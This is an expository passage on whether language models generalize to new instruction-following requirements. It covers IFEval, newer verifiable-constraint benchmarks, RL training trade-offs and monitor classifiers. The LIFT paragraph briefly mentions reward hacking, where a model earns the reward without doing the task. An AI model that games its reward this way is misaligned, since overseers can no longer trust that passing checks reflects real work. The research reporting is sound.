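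### New instructions for newer models

Current models handle most of T0's held-out tasks easily, and research on transfer has moved to instructions about the output. IFEval, a popular test, uses 25 kinds of requirement that software can check, such as a limit on length. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) adds 58 new kinds, one of which requires two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on the new requirements.

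Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's short list of requirements. The gap could also come from difficulty, because they deliberately chose challenging requirements, and keeping a ratio of statements to questions is harder than keeping to a word limit. Another of their experiments controls for this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same kinds of requirement as the test but with different numbers, for example "at most 30 sentences" in training and "at most 10" in the test. This model consistently did worse than models trained on the test's range of numbers. A model that had learned what "at most" means should have lost little, though a limit of 10 is also stricter than a limit of 30.

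Training on more varied requirements helped. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for each requirement it met, with 29 training requirements that don't overlap with the 58 in the new test. The model's score rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on that test and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tend to follow the rule at the expense of the recipe.

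Other groups have reported broader gains. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to reason about complex instructions first and found consistent improvement on the same 58 requirements, without the overfitting. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), training on one set of requirements raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.1 points on instructions for agents and 7.3 on long conversations, neither of which resembled the training data. Some of its general benchmark scores fell.

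The limit remained in October 2026. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asked models to draft a document from an outline, with requirements attached to particular sections, and scored both the document and whether it met the requirements. Frontier models still struggled with the harder parts. Training on this kind of data was also much less prone to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) than training on Pyatkin and colleagues' 29 requirements.

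Narrow fine-tuning can also undo transfer that a model already had. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes classifiers that kept doing the task they were trained on when the prompt contained an unrelated question. Later training on general instructions largely fixed this. Farajidizaji and Raina observe that most studies of instruction tuning test whether a model can do a new task, not whether it can set a familiar one aside. T0++'s failures with misleading templates are failures to set a familiar task aside, so good zero-shot scores are little evidence about them.

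It is also hard to establish that an instruction is new. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a theoretical study of prompts whose instructions never occurred with the target task in pretraining, acknowledges that nobody can generally verify this condition for a real model. Even a search of the whole training text would show only that the pairing is missing, while the theory requires that it could never have occurred. The T0 team checked that the test data for T0's held-out tasks had not leaked into its pretraining text, but that text could still contain ordinary passages in which someone asks whether one statement follows from another.
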